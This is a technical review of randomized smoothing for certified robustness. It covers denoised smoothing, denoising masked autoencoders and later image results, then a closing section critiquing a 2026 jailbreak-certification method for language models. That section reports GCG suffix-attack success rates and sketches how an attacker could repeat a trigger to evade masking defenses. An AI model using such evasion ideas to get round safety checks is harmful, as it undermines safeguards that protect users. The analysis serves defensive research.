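
### A denoiser in front of the classifier

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier is accurate on very noisy images. Ordinary classifiers aren't, because they never see such images in training. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same noise and certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5.

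Salman and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2020 called denoised smoothing. It puts a denoiser $r$ in front of a standard classifier $F$ and uses the pair as the base classifier:

$$f(x + \varepsilon) = F\big(r(x + \varepsilon)\big).$$

Denoised smoothing uses the same combination that failed in the last section, but it adds noise to many copies of the input and takes a vote. The denoiser may still enlarge some perturbations, but the vote count includes any resulting errors, and the theorem holds even if they are in the worst possible place. Even an attacker who knows every weight of both networks can't change a correctly certified answer within the radius. The method therefore relies only on the most modest of the three claims made for denoising, that the network learns to remove the kind of noise it was trained on.

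Early denoisers did not work as well as training the classifier on noisy images. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2020 denoising method certified 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 14% at radius 1.0, compared with 49% and 37% for training on noisy images. However, engineers could add the denoiser to an existing classifier without retraining it.

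In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters as the denoiser and BEiT, a standard image classifier with 305 million parameters, to classify its output. They achieved a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1.0 without training either network for this purpose.

They removed all the noise in one step, although diffusion models normally take many. Extra steps can make the images sharper, but they can also make the votes less consistent. In Lei and colleagues' tests, a five-step method certified 57.0% at radius 0.5, compared with 61.0% for a single step. The five-step method did better, at 64.6%, only when it also took a majority vote over five cleaned versions of each noisy copy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) attributes the problem to the randomness that the extra steps introduce, which a one-step denoiser avoids.

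Another weakness is that denoised images differ from the clean images the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to be robust to the denoiser's distortions and finds that this significantly improves certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Denoising masked autoencoders

A classifier doesn't need a separate denoiser if its own encoder can cope with noise. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Masked Autoencoders Help Robust Classification*, trained such an encoder by adding Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ to every pixel and hiding 75% of the image patches. The encoder received only the noisy visible patches, and the decoder was trained to reconstruct the whole clean image.

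They used a small decoder, with 8 blocks and vectors of 512 numbers, so that the encoder would have to do much of the denoising. The smaller of their two encoders had 12 blocks and vectors of 768 numbers. After pretraining, they discarded the decoder, added a linear classification layer, and fine-tuned the network on noisy labelled images. A consistency term in the loss penalized the network for giving different answers for noisy copies of the same image.

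| Base classifier | Parameters | Certified at radius 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images | 26 million | 49.0% | 37.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser and BEiT | 857 million | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Denoising masked autoencoder, Base | 87 million | 69.6% | 57.9% | 35.4% | 22.5% |
| Denoising masked autoencoder, Large | 304 million | 73.6% | 64.6% | 41.5% | 27.5% |

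The large version did better than the diffusion denoiser at every radius, with about a third as many parameters. The gap was widest at the larger radii, which require more noise.

To isolate the effect of denoising, Wu and colleagues froze the smaller encoder and trained only a linear classifier on its features. They did the same with a published encoder of the same size that had learned to fill in masked patches without noise. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the classifier on the denoising encoder certified 45.3% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 13.3% for the other. This frozen-encoder test was missing from You and colleagues' work, though here it uses random noise and a certificate instead of an attack. The result is good evidence that denoising pretraining makes features more stable under the noise used in training, because the linear layer was apparently trained only on clean images and still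 worked on noisy ones.

The benefit shrank when the noise was stronger than in pretraining. At radius 0.5, the figures were 16.7% and 6.9% with $\sigma = 0.5$, and 5.4% and 2.2% with $\sigma = 1$. The high scores in the table come from encoders that Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned at each noise level.

In their other ablations, removing the consistency term from fine-tuning lowered the large network's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 64.6% to 59.3%. Extending the smaller network's pretraining from 700 to 1,100 passes over the data raised its certified accuracy at that radius from 55.5% to 57.9%. For CIFAR-10, they continued the pretraining on that dataset's images, which raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 64.6% to 67.1%.

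None of these comparisons includes a fully fine-tuned encoder that was pretrained without noise, so we can't tell how much of the 73.6% is due to denoising. This matters because You et al. found that the choice between masking and noise made almost no difference once they fine-tuned the whole network, although they measured resistance to attacks without voting.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later methods have mostly improved speed or flexibility. Lei and colleagues train an encoder by comparing features instead of reconstructing images. They add the same noise pattern to two copies of an image at slightly different strengths, then train the encoder to give the two copies similar features while keeping the features of other images apart. These pairs cover the whole range from clean to very noisy, so the encoder learns to give clean and noisy versions of an image similar features. After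 fine-tuning, it classifies each noisy copy in a single pass.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) let the noise level vary between images, because no single level gives the largest radius for every image. The theorem assumes a fixed $\sigma$, and an attacker might exploit the choice of noise level. Sun and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the chosen level is constant throughout the certified region. A second smoothed network chooses the level and certifies that its choice is stable, and the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii.

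| ImageNet method | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Large, best noise level for each radius | 81.7% | 73.6% | 64.6% | 41.5% |
| Lei and colleagues, largest model, best noise level for each radius | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Sun and colleagues, noise level chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

Lei and colleagues describe their results as state of the art, but their comparison leaves out the denoising masked autoencoder, which has higher certified accuracy at all these radii. The difference at radius 0.5 is larger than we would expect from sampling error with 500 images. Their method's main advantage is speed. A smaller version of their model certifies 62.6% at radius 0.5 in 6 seconds per image, while the five-step diffusion method with extra voting takes over 52 minutes to reach 64.6%.

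Sun and colleagues' system improves on an earlier method that also adapts the noise to the image. But in their tables, a plain diffusion denoiser with $\sigma = 0.5$ for every image certifies more images at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 (64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%, compared with 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6%). The adaptive system does better at radius 2.0, which $\sigma = 0.5$ can't reach. One likely drawback of adapting is that the network that picks the noise level has to work under the strongest noise itself, and its certified radius limits the final one.

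*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the most striking figures, measuring attacks by their $\ell_1$ size, the sum of the absolute changes. On CIFAR-10, it reports certified accuracy of 86.1% at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3.0, while the best earlier method in its comparison falls from 69.8% to 29.2%. Its method is also nearly ten times faster than ordinary smoothing because it replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. Cohen and colleagues count the votes of the actual network, whereas this calculation gives a guarantee for the actual network only if the approximation never overestimates the radius. These figures therefore aren't directly comparable with the others.

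### Cost, accuracy and distance

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Predicting a class without certifying a radius took their system 0.15 seconds per image with 100 noisy copies. It got 65% right but abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make abstentions more frequent by choosing a perturbation just inside the radius, where the vote is nearly tied. A diffusion denoiser makes certification slower because it has to run on every copy. Lei and colleagues measured almost four minutes per certificate with only 10,000 copies, even on newer hardware.

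The noise also reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Classifier trained on noisy images | Diffusion denoiser and BEiT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 82.8% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 77.1% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 60.0% |

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* reports 88.6% accuracy for BEiT alone, so the smallest noise level lowers accuracy by about 6 percentage points and the largest by about 29. Scores can fall more on tasks that need fine detail. In *Beyond Classification*, adding strong noise and then removing it reduced the score for outlining objects from 79.3 to 61.3 and the score for retrieving pictures of the same landmark from 84.5 to 62.0. Weak noise had little effect on either score, but it allows only small certified radii.

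The certified distances are also short. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a perturbation of length 1.0 can change one pixel value by 255, a hundred values by 25 each or a thousand by 8 each. If it is spread evenly over all 150,528 values of an ordinary ImageNet picture, each value changes by less than one brightness step. The attacks in You and colleagues' tests had a length of up to 6.1. Certifying that length with 100,000 copies would require a $\sigma$ of at least 1.6, and even at radius 3.0 the best result above is 27.5%.

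Larger images allow more noise but don't remove this problem. If we enlarge a picture fourfold in each direction, each original pixel becomes 16, and averaging over them makes the noise four times weaker. We can therefore use four times the $\sigma$ and certify four times the radius, but an attack pattern enlarged the same way also has four times the norm.

*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and describes the guarantee as one against additive perturbations. Rotating a photograph slightly may leave its meaning unchanged but alter so many pixels that the result falls far outside the certified radius. If a small edit within the radius changes what the picture shows, the guarantee can also keep the model's answer the same when it should change.

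### Certificates for language models

An $\ell_2$ radius has no direct meaning for text. We could add Gaussian noise to a model's embeddings and certify a radius there, but replacing a single word may move its embedding much farther than that radius. A useful certificate for text has to cover a number of edits, and random masking can provide one.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply this idea to jailbreaks. Their system separates the fixed template around a prompt from the $N$ tokens the user supplies. For each copy of the prompt, it keeps $k$ of those tokens at random and prevents the model from attending to the rest. The model labels each copy safe or harmful, and the system uses the majority label.

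A normal model does badly on randomly masked prompts, so they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the right label from them. They call the result a "semantic denoiser", but the model never has to restore the missing words, so in this report's terms the training is noise injection without denoising.

If an attacker replaces $r$ of the user's tokens, some copies will have all the replaced tokens masked. The model can't tell these copies from copies of the original prompt, so their labels stay the same. The share of such copies is

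$$\rho = \binom{N-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k} \;\leq\; \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^r.$$

All the other copies might change their votes. In the worst case, the leading label loses a share $1 - \rho$ and the other label gains it, so the majority is safe if

$$p_A - p_B > 2(1 - \rho).$$

Cheng and colleagues' proof ends with the condition $p_A - p_B > 2 - 2\rho$, but their theorem and algorithm use $p_A - p_B > 1 - 2\rho$, which is easier to satisfy. This error invalidates the reported certificates.

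In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model labels a copy wrongly if it contains a certain trigger token and correctly otherwise. Without the trigger, the vote is unanimous and the margin is 1. Their preferred setting keeps 70% of the tokens, so if an attacker replaces one token with the trigger, 70% of the copies contain it and the majority vote is wrong. The printed theorem still certifies this prompt against one replacement, because $\rho = 0.3$ and the margin of 1 exceeds $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$.

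The margin can't exceed 1, so the correct condition requires $\rho$ to be above one half. The table compares the reported radii with the largest number of replacements this condition allows, even with a perfect model and a very long prompt.

| Share of tokens kept | Reported median radius | Most replacements the proof allows | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
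| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. The only setting in the table that could certify more than one replacement leaves the model's accuracy not far above 25%. At the preferred setting, the method certifies nothing. The reported median of 8 is too high even for the printed condition, which allows at most 7 replacements when the model keeps 70% of the tokens and all 100,000 votes agree, at 99.9% confidence.

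A corrected version would still rest on narrow assumptions. Cheng and colleagues say their attacker can replace, insert or delete tokens, but the proof compares prompts position by position and covers only replacements. Many jailbreaks lengthen the prompt by appending text. Tao and colleagues also found that a single misspelling can change several tokens. The proof assumes that the attacker cannot alter the template, and the certificate covers only the label, not what the model then writes. The certified accuracy that Cheng and colleagues report counts only harmful prompts that the system refuses, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

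Their attack tests don't depend on the theorem. GCG, a gradient-based method that searches for harmful suffixes, succeeded 84.2% of the time on the original model and 1.2% of the time with masking and voting. Random masking may well disrupt suffixes that work only when nearly every token is present. An attacker who knows about the masking could repeat a short trigger throughout the prompt so that most masked copies still contain it.
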